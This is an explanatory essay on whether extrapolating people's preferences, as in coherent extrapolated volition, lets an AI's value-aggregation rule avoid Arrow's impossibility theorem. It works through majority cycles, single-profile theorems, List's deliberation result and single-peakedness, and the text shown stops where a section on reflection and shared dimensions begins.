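# Does idealizing people's preferences avoid Arrow's impossibility theorem?

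## What do extrapolated volition and Arrow's theorem each say?

Extrapolated volition is what a person would want after a specified idealization, such as knowing more and thinking longer. The idea comes up mainly in debates about which goals to give a very powerful artificial intelligence. People often ask for things they would not want if they understood the consequences, so a system able to carry out any request to the letter could do great harm. One response is to have the system act on people's idealized wishes instead. The best-known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in a 2004 paper of the same name. Under CEV, an AI would act on the wishes that humanity's extrapolated volitions agree on.

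An AI with one set of goals needs some way of combining the extrapolated volitions of billions of people. Social choice theory, the study of collective decision procedures, has dealt with that problem since the eighteenth century, though for the actual preferences of voters and citizens. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), the economist Kenneth Arrow proved the field's most famous theorem, that no procedure for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a handful of modest-looking conditions all at once. If the theorem applies to idealized wishes, CEV and similar proposals have to give up at least one of those conditions, but idealization may change the wishes enough to avoid this.

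### From what Fred asks for to what Fred wants

Yudkowsky introduces the idea with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is box A but his volition is box B, because he would have chosen box B if he had known where the diamond was. Someone who knows the truth and hands him box A has followed his instructions without helping him. Fred wanted box A only to get the diamond, and he will predictably wish he had taken box B.

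This case is easy because the idealized Fred knows only one fact that the real Fred doesn't. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and asks what he would want the code of an AI to look like. To answer, Fred would need years of education, new skills and views on moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Different educations might well lead him to different answers, and today's Fred might not recognize the person giving them. So any proposal to act on extrapolated volitions must state a procedure for getting from actual people to idealized ones. That procedure is extrapolation, and CEV specifies it in four clauses.

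The clause "knew more" corrects mistakes of fact like the one about the boxes. "Thought faster" covers conclusions that a person would reach with more time or brainpower. For example, someone might plan to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought they would see and prefer a much simpler way.

The condition "were more the people we wished we were" deals with desires that a person would disown. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to kill a man named Steve because, he says, Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. In fact, Fred simply hates Steve and has made up this justification. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his plan if he hated Steve less. His extrapolated volition therefore doesn't include the killing.

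The remaining clause, "had grown up farther together", requires the procedure to predict how people would influence one another as they learned and matured, including the social pressures that tend to make them kinder. Yudkowsky did not want to extrapolate each person as if they had developed alone.

Better information can change Fred's ranking of the boxes without changing what he cares about, but the clauses about self-improvement and growing up together can change that too. If extrapolation is to bring people with different values into agreement, it will probably have to do so largely through those two clauses, whose results are also the hardest to predict.

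### Extrapolating people and combining them

All four clauses turn each actual person into an idealized one, but none specifies what to do if the idealized people disagree. This is true even of "grown up farther together". People influence one another during the extrapolation, but each still has their own volition at the end, just as jurors still have to vote after deliberating.

Yudkowsky discusses how to combine people's wishes under a separate heading, coherence. He warns that coherence is "not a simple question of a majority vote", because the strength and clarity of wishes count as well as the number of people who hold them. A strong, settled preference of 10 per cent of humanity might offset a weak and confused one of 60 per cent. In a later wiki article that he edited, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI does what extrapolated people would want, to the extent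 that most of them would want the same things. Both versions leave many details of how to combine wishes open.

Yudkowsky also meant CEV only as a starting point. If people's extrapolated volitions favoured some other arrangement, the system should rewrite or replace itself. The initial version must still contain some way of combining answers, because an AI that asks humanity what should replace CEV will get billions of them and need to turn them into one.

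### Three groups and three futures

In social choice theory, each person ranks the options from best to worst, possibly with ties. The ranking is complete, meaning that it compares every pair of options, and transitive, meaning that someone who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. A *profile* is a list with one such ranking for each person. An *aggregation rule* turns each profile in its *domain*, the set of profiles it must handle, into one collective ranking or choice. Domains grow quickly with the number of options and people. Counting ties, three options allow 13 rankings, so three people can produce 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 profiles.

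Arrow's framework uses ordinal rankings, which show which option a person prefers but not by how much. Arrow left out strength of preference because he thought it meaningless to add one person's utility to another's.

Suppose that an AI has finished extrapolating everyone and finds three futures still in contention. Future L puts liberty first, W puts welfare first and K puts knowledge first. People fall into three groups:

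| Share of people | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | L | W | K |
| 35 per cent | W | K | L |
| 25 per cent | K | L | W |

Each of these rankings is consistent. The obvious way to combine them is to compare the futures two at a time and let the majority decide. L beats W by 65 to 35, since the groups of 40 and 25 per cent both rank it higher. W beats K by 75 to 25. A consistent ranking would then put L above K, but 60 per cent of people prefer K to L. This circular pattern is called a *majority cycle*. It leaves no *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other in a pairwise vote.

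This is a problem for an AI that is supposed to act for everyone, because whichever future it brings about, a majority of at least 60 per cent would have preferred a particular one of the others. Holding the votes one after another doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on the order, and whoever sets the order can choose the future. If the AI compares L with W first and then compares the winner with K, K wins. If it starts with W and K, L wins, and if it starts with K and L, W wins.

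The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785, and they are now known as Condorcet's paradox. The textbook version has three groups of equal size, while Arrow used three voters choosing between disarmament, cold war and hot war. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, cycles should be probable in large electorates if every possible profile is equally likely, but even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer. The example with L, W and K therefore shows a possibility that a rule may have to deal with, but it is not a forecast of what extrapolation would find.

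### Arrow's five conditions

Condorcet and his successors broadly looked for a better rule than majority voting by proposing particular rules and studying how each behaved. Arrow instead listed properties that a good rule should have and asked which rules have all of them. He called these properties value judgements and accepted that people might question them, so we should ask why anyone would want an AI acting for everyone to satisfy each one. The list below is the modern version, which has weak Pareto in place of two conditions in Arrow's 1950 paper. Arrow derived the Pareto property in his proof.

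*Unrestricted domain* means that the rule must give a result for every logically possible profile. Arrow pictured a society choosing its rule before it knows what its members prefer, so the rule has to handle whatever preferences they turn out to have. The designers of an AI would be in the same position, since they would have to specify how to combine extrapolated volitions before the system had worked out any of them. If the rule gave no result for an unexpected profile, it would fail after the system was already running.

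For every profile, the result must be a complete and transitive ranking, perhaps with ties. This condition, *social ordering*, rules out cycles. Arrow first defended it as part of what it means to choose rationally. The economist James Buchanan objected that a society is not a person and need not be rational like one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Arrow later gave a different reason: with a transitive ranking, the final choice does not depend on the path taken to it. This seems the better argument for an AI. Even people who don't think of humanity as a rational agent can object if the order in which a machine happens to compare three futures determines which one everybody gets.

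*Weak Pareto* requires the collective ranking to put a above b whenever every person strictly prefers a to b. An AI that violated it would be overriding everyone it was supposed to act for. Unanimity deserves little respect when it rests on error. For example, two men may both prefer fighting a duel to calling it off because each overrates his own chances, even though no single estimate of the odds would make the duel attractive to both. The "knew more" clause should remove this kind of agreement, so weak Pareto is somewhat easier to defend for extrapolated preferences than for actual ones.

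*Independence of irrelevant alternatives*, or independence for short, requires that the collective ranking of two options depend only on how people rank those two. The Borda count, a popular rule, breaks this condition. With three options, it gives two points for each first place and one for each second. For every hundred people in the example above, W gets 110 points, L 105 and K 85, so W wins. Now suppose the group of 25 per cent comes to think slightly less of K and ranks the futures L, K, W. Nobody has changed their mind about L and W, yet L now has 130 points to W's 110 and moves ahead. With an AI, the worry is that the verdict between two futures could depend on opinions about a third that will never come about, and the number of conceivable third futures is enormous.

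Independence is also the most disputed condition on the list. In the 2000 US presidential election, it would require the collective ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush to ignore voters' opinions of Ralph Nader, even though he was on the ballot and relevant in the everyday sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as surprising how little anyone has written to justify the condition.

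The last requirement is *non-dictatorship*: there must be no person whose strict preferences always become the collective ones, whatever everybody else wants. Yudkowsky shared the motive. He held that the programmers of such an AI deserve no larger vote than anyone else, and he worried about a small group hijacking the future of humankind. The formal definition is a little broader than the word suggests. In a committee of three that decides by majority, a member who has no views and always copies his neighbour is always on the winning side. That makes him a dictator in Arrow's sense, although he has no power at all. This can't happen when the domain is unrestricted, because a dictator must then prevail even in profiles where everyone else is against him.

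### The theorem

Arrow's theorem is that no aggregation rule satisfies all five conditions when a finite group of two or more people ranks at least three options. With only two options, majority preferences cannot cycle, and majority voting satisfies all five. With three or more, majority voting satisfies every condition except social ordering.

Put another way, any rule that satisfies the other four conditions will produce a cycle for some profile, just as majority voting does. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025) proves this version directly. It also proves a stronger result: for any such rule, some profile produces a cycle through every option, so none can count as first. A cycle among only three options out of a hundred might do little damage, since another option could still rank above all three.

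The usual proof relies on showing that if a group can get its way on one pair of options when everyone else disagrees, it is decisive on every pair, meaning that it gets its way whatever others want. Suppose a group gets its way on L over W even when everyone else prefers W. Suppose also that its members rank the futures L, W, K, while everyone outside the group puts W first and orders the other two however they like. The collective ranking has L above W because the group gets its way, and W above K because everybody agrees on that, so by social ordering it has L above K. The outsiders could rank L and K either way, and by independence the position of W cannot affect the result, so the group gets its way on L over K whatever others want. The same reasoning with the options exchanged extends the group's power to every pair.

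Any decisive group with at least two members also contains a smaller decisive group. Suppose the group is divided into parts A and B. A ranks the futures L, W, K, B ranks them W, K, L, and everyone outside the group ranks them K, L, W. All of A and B prefer W to K, so the collective does too. If the collective also ranks L above K, A has prevailed against everyone else, so A is decisive by itself. If it doesn't, K is at least level with L, which places W above L. B has then prevailed against everyone else on that pair, so B is decisive by itself. By weak Pareto, the group consisting of everyone is decisive, so repeating the division ends with a decisive group of one person, who is a dictator.

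The shrinking step uses the rankings of the three groups in the example, and it works only because unrestricted domain requires the rule to handle them. Arrow wrote that majority voting is unsatisfactory unless one can rule out the "trouble-breeding" patterns of preference in advance, and his 1950 version of the domain condition covered only the profiles that one's background assumptions admit. For example, if people are dividing a pie and each is known to care only about the size of his own slice, the rule need not handle the case where someone wants a smaller one. Majority voting satisfies all the remaining conditions on some restricted domains, including some where most people always share one ranking and some where an odd number of people judge the options along a single common scale.

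Extrapolation changes people's rankings before a rule combines them, so it might restrict the domain in a similar way. Can it prevent profiles like that of the three groups?

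## Does the theorem still apply once preferences have been idealized?

*A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), an anonymous post on the web forum LessWrong, argued that CEV cannot always meet Arrow's conditions because no algorithm for combining ordinal preferences can. The post then discussed whether measuring the strength of preferences would help. It did not address which preference profiles extrapolation could produce, which matters because the theorem depends on unrestricted domain, the condition that any profile is allowed. In the comments, Qiaochu Yuan warned against taking theorems too seriously, since they often no longer hold if one relaxes their assumptions even slightly.

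### Extrapolation and aggregation as two steps

Any proposal of this kind has two steps. Extrapolation (E) takes people as they are and returns a profile of idealized rankings. An aggregation rule (F) then turns that profile into one collective ranking. F only needs to handle the profiles that E can produce. If E never produces certain profiles, whatever people are like at the start, then F does not need an unrestricted domain, and Arrow's theorem alone does not rule out a good F.

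Arrow's other conditions make little sense for E and F taken together, even though people's actual preferences can come in any combination. If everyone shared Fred's mistake about the diamond, everyone would prefer box A, but a good procedure would still give them box B, which violates weak Pareto for actual preferences. The combined procedure also needs more than people's actual rankings, since two people can prefer the same box for different reasons and want different things once they know more. The conditions therefore have to apply to F and to idealized rankings.

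### What extrapolation might leave for the rule to do

At best, E would give everyone the same ranking. The political theorist Jon Elster, quoted in List's *Group communication and the transformation of judgments* (2011), described a similar hope for public debate: "a rational discussion would tend to produce unanimous preferences". F could then adopt the shared ranking. This would make everyone a dictator in Arrow's sense, but Feldman and Serrano rightly call such dictators innocuous in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (2008), since nobody gets their way against anyone else.

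E might instead leave people disagreeing in an orderly way. For example, majority voting can satisfy Arrow's remaining conditions if everyone judges the futures along one common scale. Economists call a domain *Arrow-consistent* if some rule can satisfy those conditions on it, but many orderly domains are not Arrow-consistent. In *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*, Le Breton and Weymark (2002) surveyed preferences with the structure economists normally assume. In one case, people choose between packages of several public goods, and everyone wants more of each good and prefers balanced packages to lopsided ones. For rules that produce a collective ranking, some version of the impossibility usually survives. The exception is when the options vary along a single dimension and preferences are single-peaked, meaning that people like options less the farther they are from a favourite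 in either direction. This is discouraging because possible futures for humanity differ in many ways.

Even very wide agreement may not be enough to avoid Arrow's result. Suppose E leads everyone to rank a million futures in the same order, all of them below L, W and K, but each person could still rank those three in any order. By independence, the collective ranking of L, W and K can depend only on how people rank those three, so agreement about the other million doesn't help. On L, W and K, F is a rule with an unrestricted domain, so Arrow's theorem implies that some person decides between them whatever everyone else wants. Since everyone agrees about all the other futures, that person always gets their way on those too and is a dictator in the full sense. The remaining disagreement in this example concerns the three best options, which are the ones an AI would actually be choosing between.

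Making each person's preferences more consistent doesn't help E avoid the theorem either. Longer reflection might remove any gaps or cycles in a person's preferences, but that would bring them closer to the complete and transitive rankings that Arrow's theorem already assumes. In the three-group example, majorities cycle even though each group is consistent. To avoid the theorem, E would have to make different people's rankings more alike.

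### If there is only one humanity

F may seem to need a good answer for only one of these possible profiles, because there is only one humanity and E will run only once.

Economists had this argument decades ago. In 1938 Abram Bergson proposed a social welfare function, a ranking of social states that rests on explicit value judgements, and Paul Samuelson developed the idea. Samuelson held that Arrow's theorem does not apply to it, because it needs only one of the possible profiles: "It could be any one, but it is only one." In a related objection quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ian Little argued that if people's tastes change, we have a new world and a new social ordering, which need not resemble the old one. On this view independence does not constrain the social ordering, since it compares a rule's results for different profiles.

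Social choice theorists answered with impossibility theorems for a single profile. Parks proved one in *An Impossibility Theorem for Fixed Preferences* (1976), and Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng independently published another the same year. Both theorems replace independence with *neutrality*, which requires the collective ranking to treat two pairs of options alike if everyone's preferences between one pair match their preferences between the other.

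Feldman and Serrano give a short proof for two people. Suppose Ann ranks the futures L, W, K, Ben ranks them K, L, W, and neither is ever indifferent between two options. Both prefer L to W, so the collective does too. They disagree about L and K. If the collective ranks L above K, Ann has won a dispute with Ben, and by neutrality she must win all of them. If it ranks K above L, Ben wins all of them. If it ranks K level with L, it must also rank K above W, because it ranks L above W. Ben prefers K to W and Ann prefers W to K, so Ben has won a dispute and must win the rest.

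With more people, the single profile has to be more varied for the proof to work. According to Feldman and Serrano, Parks's version needs at least 3ⁿ options for n people, which for eight billion people is a number with almost four billion digits. Their own version needs far fewer options but still requires particular patterns of disagreement. In one of their examples, three people rank four options abcd, cabd and acdb, and majority voting gives the consistent ranking acbd. If the third person swaps a and b, majority voting produces a cycle. So even with only one profile, both the proof and the consistency of majority voting depend on which preferences E produces.

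Samuelson replied by rejecting neutrality. In his example, two hungry people have 100 chocolates between them, and each wants them all. If one person has all 100, many people would approve of giving one to the other. But every further transfer in the same direction has the same supporter and the same opponent, so if the collective prefers the first transfer, neutrality requires it to prefer giving the second person everything.

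Feldman and Serrano answer that the collective could rank all the divisions equally, and that majority voting satisfies neutrality, as does any rule that depends only on who prefers what. The first answer is a large concession, because a rule that ranks an even split equal to 100 to nothing is not much use for deciding who gets what. The second is a good reason to take neutrality seriously in voting. An AI comparing futures could also look at what the futures contain, such as who is rich and who is poor. But somebody would then have to decide which features count, and Yudkowsky did not want the programmers to have that influence.

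Without neutrality, a rule can avoid dictators while using only people's rankings. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, describe one for sharing out a stock of goods. For each person, the rule finds the fraction of the whole stock that they would like as much as their own share. It then ranks divisions by the lowest of these fractions. Suppose Ann finds one division as good as 40 per cent of the stock and Ben finds it as good as 55 per cent, while for another division the figures are 30 and 70. The rule ranks the first division higher because its lowest figure is 40 rather than 30. The rule treats everyone alike and never compares their utilities. But it compares two divisions using people's opinions of other options, the fractions of the stock, so it violates independence once its domain contains a reasonable variety of profiles.

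The economist Amartya Sen had already identified this as the real disagreement. Samuelson allowed the one profile to be any profile, so in effect his rule had an unrestricted domain and no condition linking its results for different profiles. Fleurbaey and Mongin agree that the number of profiles was irrelevant. Samuelson's approach escapes Arrow's theorem by giving up independence.

### Choosing the rule in advance

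The designers of an AI have to choose F before anyone knows the idealized profile, so they need to know how F would behave on every profile they cannot rule out.

If they ran E first and it returned the profile of the three groups, they could pick the future through their choice of F, since each of L, W and K wins under some order of votes. They could prevent this by committing in advance to a method for choosing F. But such a method would lead from each possible profile to a collective result, so it would itself be an aggregation rule, and Arrow's theorem would apply to it.

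Independence is also useful when only one profile is real, because E may get some of that profile wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions checking how much a result depends on errors in the input as one reason to consider several profiles. Under the Borda count, W beat L until a quarter of people came to think slightly less of K. Mispredicting those people's views of K would therefore reverse the result between L and W, even if the system predicted everyone's view of that pair correctly. A rule that satisfies independence prevents this kind of error.

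Political theorists have had a similar dispute about democracy. William Riker used Arrow's theorem to attack the idea that laws should express the will of the people, and critics replied that majority cycles are rare in practice. Ingham (2018), in *Why Arrow's Theorem Matters for Political Theory*, argues that this reply fails even if cycles never occur. An AI's designers could safely leave troublesome profiles out of F's domain only if they had good reason, before running E, to think that E cannot produce them.

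### Extrapolating one question at a time

List proved a theorem about what maps like E can do. He was modelling group discussion, which begins with one profile of people's judgements and ends with another, much like Yudkowsky's clause about growing up together. The judgements concern logically connected propositions. These can include statements such as "L is better than W", so rankings are a special case. List considered five conditions:

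- People can start with any combination of complete and consistent judgements.
- Everyone's judgements are still complete and consistent at the end.
- If everyone agrees about everything at the start, nothing changes.
- Each person's own starting judgements make a difference to their final ones in at least one case.
- A person's final judgement on a proposition depends only on what people originally thought about that proposition.

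For rankings of three or more options, the only process that meets all five conditions is one in which nobody ever changes their mind.

The difficulty can arise with a single person. Suppose extrapolation reverses her ranking of L and W, whatever she thinks of K, and leaves her other comparisons alone. If she starts with the ranking L, K, W, she ends up with a cycle, preferring W to L, L to K and K to W. Letting other people influence her may not help. If everyone in the three-group example adopted the majority's view of each pair, each person would have the majority's cyclic preferences.

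List's proof relies on a version of Arrow's theorem for judgements. The process takes everybody's starting judgements and produces Fred's final ones, so it is formally an aggregation rule whose result is Fred's opinion. The theorem implies that this rule has a dictator, so Fred always ends up with one particular person's starting judgements. If that person were somebody else, Fred's own starting judgements would never make a difference, which the fourth condition rules out. Fred must therefore keep his own judgements, and so must everyone else.

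Extrapolation need not meet all five conditions. For instance, new facts can overturn a consensus. Suppose a fourth future, X, turns out to be a disaster, and E moves X to the bottom of everyone's ranking and changes nothing else. E then treats each pair of futures separately, keeps every ranking consistent and changes minds, because it gives up the condition that a complete consensus survives. But people still disagree about L, W and K exactly as before. List doesn't expect much from dropping this condition, since the theorem holds without it when the propositions are somewhat more strongly connected.

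He thinks the last condition is the most plausible one to give up, so that people revise connected judgements together. For example, they could take the comparisons in some order and adopt the majority's original view of each, unless it conflicts with what they have already settled, in which case they accept what the earlier judgements imply. If the three groups start with L against W and then take W against K, everyone ends up with the ranking L, W, K. If they start with K against L and then take L against W, everyone ends up with K, L, W.

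This E produces unanimity, so F has no disagreement left to resolve, but the order of the questions has determined what everyone agrees on. The aggregation problem has moved from F into E. List makes the general point that if a process must always end in consensus, finding such a process amounts to finding an aggregation rule.

A system that extrapolated one question at a time would therefore have trouble bringing people closer together on L, W and K. If it worked out everyone's idealized view of each pair without regard to the third option, it could not in general both change people's minds and keep their rankings consistent. It would have to extrapolate whole rankings, or whole outlooks. People's idealized views of L and W could then depend on which other questions the system considered at the same time, so whoever chose the questions could influence the answers. List adds that people could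 gain by misreporting their views, though that matters only if the system has to ask for them.

List also describes a process that doesn't end in consensus. It finds the line on which the most people already have single-peaked rankings and moves everyone else to the nearest ranking that fits. In the three-group example, that line runs from L through W to K and fits 75 per cent of people. The other 25 per cent, who rank the futures K, L, W, swap their lower two to get K, W, L. Majority voting then gives the consistent ranking W, K, L. So an E that always gives F manageable profiles is at least logically possible.

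Whether real reflection works like this is an empirical question, and List says his model needs testing. In this example, L beat W by 65 to 35 before the change, and W beats L by 60 to 40 afterwards, because a quarter of people switched sides. They switched only because their ranking did not fit the most common line, which is no reason to think they would prefer W to L if they knew more.

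## What kind of agreement is enough for majority rule to work?

Majority voting can give a consistent ranking even when people disagree about which future is best. When List's process moved a quarter of people onto a line running from L through W to K, the majority cycle disappeared, although all of them kept their favourite. The economist Duncan Black explained in 1948 why such lines help prevent cycles.

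### One line, many favourites

A profile is *single-peaked* if the options can be arranged on one line so that everyone's preferences peak just once along it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives tax rates as an example. A libertarian may want a low rate and a socialist a high one, but each likes a rate less the farther it is from their ideal in either direction.

The condition restricts only how someone ranks options on the same side of their favourite. Someone whose ideal rate is 30 per cent must prefer 40 to 50 and 20 to 10, but may rank 20 and 40 either way. An equivalent test, often easier to apply, is that for any three options on the line, nobody puts the one between the other two in last place.

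Any single ranking passes this test on some line, such as the one that lists the options from best to worst. The condition is demanding because everyone's ranking has to fit the same line. People have meta-agreement when they agree on what the line represents, even if they disagree on the best option.

In the original three-group example, no line fits everyone, because one of the three futures has to be in the middle, and each is some group's last choice. If W is in the middle, the 25 per cent who rank the futures K, L, W fail the test. If K is in the middle, the 40 per cent group fails, and if L is, the 35 per cent group fails.

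Once the 25 per cent switch to K, W, L, nobody ranks W last any more. W then beats L by 60 to 40 and K by 75 to 25. K also beats L by 60 to 40, so L comes last even though it has the most first choices.

### Why the median favourite wins

Black showed that the median person's favourite beats every other option. To see why, suppose that the number of people is odd and nobody is indifferent between any two options. Order the people by their favourites, from the left end of the line to the right, and call the middle person's favourite M.

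The median person prefers M to any option X on its left. So does everyone who comes after her, because their favourites are at M or to its right, which makes X farther away than M. Together these people are more than half, so M beats X. The same argument in the other direction shows that M beats every option to its right, so M is a Condorcet winner.

We can find the rest of the ranking by removing M and repeating the argument. Everyone's preferences over the remaining options are still single-peaked on the same line, so one of those options beats all the others and takes second place. Repeating this gives a complete ranking in which each option beats everything below it, so majorities cannot cycle. In the repaired three-group example, the first 40 per cent of people favour L and the next 35 per cent favour W, so the halfway point falls among those who favour W.

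Ties can cause trouble when the number of people is even. Suppose two people rank the futures K, L, W and W, K, L. Both prefer K to L, but they split on the other two pairs. Majority voting then ties L with W and W with K but puts K above L, which is not a consistent ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a fix by the economist Hervé Moulin, which adds one "phantom" voter with a fixed ranking that fits the line. Exact ties would be rare among billions of people.

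List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, point out that the median choice can be seen as an attractive "compromise". Whether it is one depends on how people's preferences are distributed. Suppose 51 per cent rank three futures L, W, K from best to worst, and 49 per cent rank them K, W, L. The two groups disagree about every pair, but the profile is single-peaked. The median person favours L, so L wins and almost half of humanity gets the future it likes least, even though nobody ranks W below second. Black's result guarantees that the majority ranking is consistent, but that ranking can still treat a large minority badly.

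### Which condition has gone

On single-peaked profiles, apart from the problem with ties, majority voting satisfies social ordering, the only Arrow condition it fails when any profile is allowed. It also satisfies non-dictatorship, as long as the domain is varied enough that no one is always the median. But it gives up unrestricted domain, since it no longer has to handle profiles that aren't single-peaked along any line.

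The designers of an AI would need to know that extrapolation will always produce a profile that fits some line, but they would not need to know which line in advance. Majority voting only counts how many people prefer one option to another, so it gives a consistent ranking on every single-peaked profile, even if different profiles fit different lines. The designers would need to know the line only if they used a phantom voter, because its ranking has to fit the line.

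### Agreement without a line

Amartya Sen showed in 1966 that a weaker condition, *value restriction*, is also enough. Among any three options, there must be at least one that nobody ranks best, that nobody ranks in the middle, or that nobody ranks worst. Single-peaked profiles meet this condition because nobody ranks the middle option on the line worst.

Other profiles meet it without fitting any line. Suppose everyone thinks that putting welfare first would be either the best choice or the worst:

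| Share of people | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | W | L | K |
| 25 per cent | W | K | L |
| 45 per cent | L | K | W |

Each future is somebody's last choice, so the profile is not single-peaked. Majority rule still produces no cycle, because W beats both of the others by 55 to 45 and L beats K by 75 to 25. An option that everyone ranks either first or last beats both of the others if most people rank it first, and loses to both if most rank it last. In a cycle of three, each option has to beat one of the others and lose to the other, so such an option can't be in one unless there is a tie.

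*Partial single-peakedness* (Feld and Grofman, 1986) gives the general reason why value restriction works. Suppose a majority prefers L to W, another prefers W to K and a third prefers K to L. Any two majorities of the same population share at least one member, so somebody must prefer both L to W and W to K, and therefore rank the futures L, W, K. By the same reasoning, somebody must rank them W, K, L and somebody else K, L, W. These are the rankings of the three groups in the original example, and a cycle in this direction requires all three. A cycle in the other direction requires all three of the reverse rankings.

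In each of these sets of three rankings, every future appears once in first place, once in the middle and once in last place. So if there is a future that nobody ranks in one of those places, each set is missing a ranking and neither cycle can occur. When no two futures tie, checking them three at a time is enough, because every longer majority cycle contains a cycle of three.

Value restriction is more flexible than single-peakedness when there are many options, because people can agree in different ways about different sets of three. They might agree that one option is never the worst in one set, and agree about another set only that one option is never in the middle. But the condition is not much easier to meet for any particular set. Two of the six possible rankings put a given option in a given place, so value restriction excludes those two and allows at most four.

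### How many rankings fit one line

The share of rankings that are single-peaked on a given line falls quickly as the number of options grows. We can count these rankings by building one from the bottom up. The worst option must be at one end of the line, because a single-peaked ranking never puts an option below others on both sides of it. Once that option is removed, the next worst must be at one end of what remains. There are two choices at each step until only one option is left, so 2^(k−1) of the k! (1 × 2 × ... × k) possible rankings of *k* options are single-peaked.

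| Options | Possible strict rankings | Single-peaked on a given line | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 67 per cent |
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 33 per cent |
| 5 | 120 | 16 | 13 per cent |
| 7 | 5,040 | 64 | 1.3 per cent |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 512 | 0.014 per cent |

The condition requires a lot of agreement, because only the two options at the ends of the line can be anyone's last choice. If an AI were comparing ten futures, there would have to be eight that no one in the world considered the worst.

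These shares are not probabilities, because people don't choose their rankings at random. If everyone judged tax rates by how far they are from their own ideal rate, all their rankings would fit the line however many rates were on offer. Still, Feld and Grofman think there are practically no political situations in which everyone's preferences over all the options are single-peaked. With eight billion people, a single exception would break the condition.

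### Coming close

It is more realistic to hope that most people's rankings fit one line. The usual measure, *proximity to single-peakedness*, is the largest share of people whose rankings are single-peaked on the same line. The original three-group example scores 75 per cent, and the repaired version scores 100 per cent.

A score of 75 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because with three options and no ties the score cannot be below two thirds. Each ranking fits two of the three possible lines (a line and its mirror image count as one), so a line fits two thirds of people on average, and the best line fits at least that many. With five options the minimum is only 13 per cent. List and colleagues therefore also calculate how far a score is from the minimum towards 100 per cent. The three-group example is only a quarter of the way.

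Even a score very close to 100 per cent doesn't guarantee a consistent result. Suppose 1,000 people hold the three original rankings in different proportions:

| People | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 499 | L | W | K |
| 499 | W | K | L |
| 2 | K | L | W |

The line from L through W to K fits 998 of the 1,000 people. But L beats W by 501 to 499, W beats K by 998 to 2, and K beats L by 501 to 499, so majorities still cycle. Feld and Grofman give a general version in which one person who doesn't fit the line is enough to cause a cycle, however large the number of people, provided it is odd.

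Majority rule can work even when the score is much lower. In an earlier version of their paper, List, Luskin and colleagues (2006) describe five people whose rankings together score only 80 per cent. With the options renamed, the rankings are L, W, K; K, W, L; W, L, K; W, K, L; and L, K, W. The last ranking does not fit the line, but W still beats each of the other futures by three votes to two.

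The two exceptions among the 1,000 people have so much influence because the other 998 are evenly split between L and W, and between K and L. If the people who fit the line decide every pair by a margin larger than the number of exceptions, the exceptions cannot change any result. An AI's designers would therefore need to know the margins as well as the proximity score.

The cycle among the 1,000 people is also less serious than the original one. If the AI chose L or W, only 501 people would prefer the future that beats it, compared with at least 60 per cent in the original example. But majority voting still gives no ranking, so it violates social ordering on a domain that contains every profile with a score of at least 99.8 per cent.

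### Why closeness still helps

Cycles become less likely as profiles get closer to single-peaked, at least when the rankings are random. List and colleagues generated a million random profiles over three options and reported results for groups of 101 people. The closer a profile was to single-peaked, the more likely it was to have a Condorcet winner. Simulations with more than three options gave similar results.

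Random profiles often have a Condorcet winner anyway. According to List and colleagues, if all rankings are equally likely, the probability that a very large group has none is about 8.8 per cent for three options, 25.1 per cent for five and 36.9 per cent for seven. Most of these random profiles have proximity scores near the minimum, so a score well above it is evidence that a real population's preferences are not random.

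The political scientist Richard Niemi had found the same pattern in simulations in 1969. He also found that, for a fixed level of proximity, a consistent majority ranking became more likely as the group grew. Feld and Grofman explain this by cancelling opposite rankings. Someone who ranks the futures L, W, K and someone who ranks them K, W, L disagree about every pair, so removing both leaves every majority margin unchanged. Once all such pairs of people are removed, at most three different rankings remain. Majorities cycle only if these are the three rankings that a cycle needs and each is held by fewer than half of the remaining people.

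A ranking that doesn't fit the line is therefore harmless if enough people hold its opposite. On the line from L through W to K, two rankings don't fit (K, L, W and L, K, W), but their opposites (W, L, K and W, K, L) do. As more people fit the line, these opposites become more likely to outnumber the exceptions. In a large random population, the exceptions also tend to cancel each other, because the two rankings are about equally common and disagree about K and L.

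None of the 1,000 people ranks the futures W, L, K, which is the reverse of the two exceptions' ranking, so nothing cancels those two. If two of the people who rank them W, K, L swapped K and L, the cycle would disappear. L would beat both W and K by 501 to 499, and W would still beat K by 998 to 2.

This kind of cancelling can let a small group decide the majority ranking. Feld and Grofman show that this happens when most of a large society has random preferences and the small group has coherent ones. If eight billion people ranked two futures at random, the two sides would typically differ by about 90,000 votes, so a million people who agreed would almost certainly get their way. The ranking would be consistent, but it would reflect the views of about one person in eight thousand.

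It is doubtful that the exceptions would cancel after extrapolation, because people who had thought carefully would usually have reasons for their rankings that others might share. For example, people who care most about knowledge might conclude that free inquiry depends on liberty and rank the futures K, L, W. Nothing guarantees that a similar number of people would have reasons for the opposite ranking. In the original three-group example, 25 per cent hold the ranking K, L, W and nobody holds its opposite, so majorities cycle however large the population is.

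## Does reflection lead people to a shared dimension?

Majority rule has a good chance of working when most people's rankings fit a single dimension. Some political theorists think discussion tends to produce such a dimension, even when people remain as divided as before about what to do. Extrapolation might have the same effect, since it also gives people more information, more time to think and more influence on one another.

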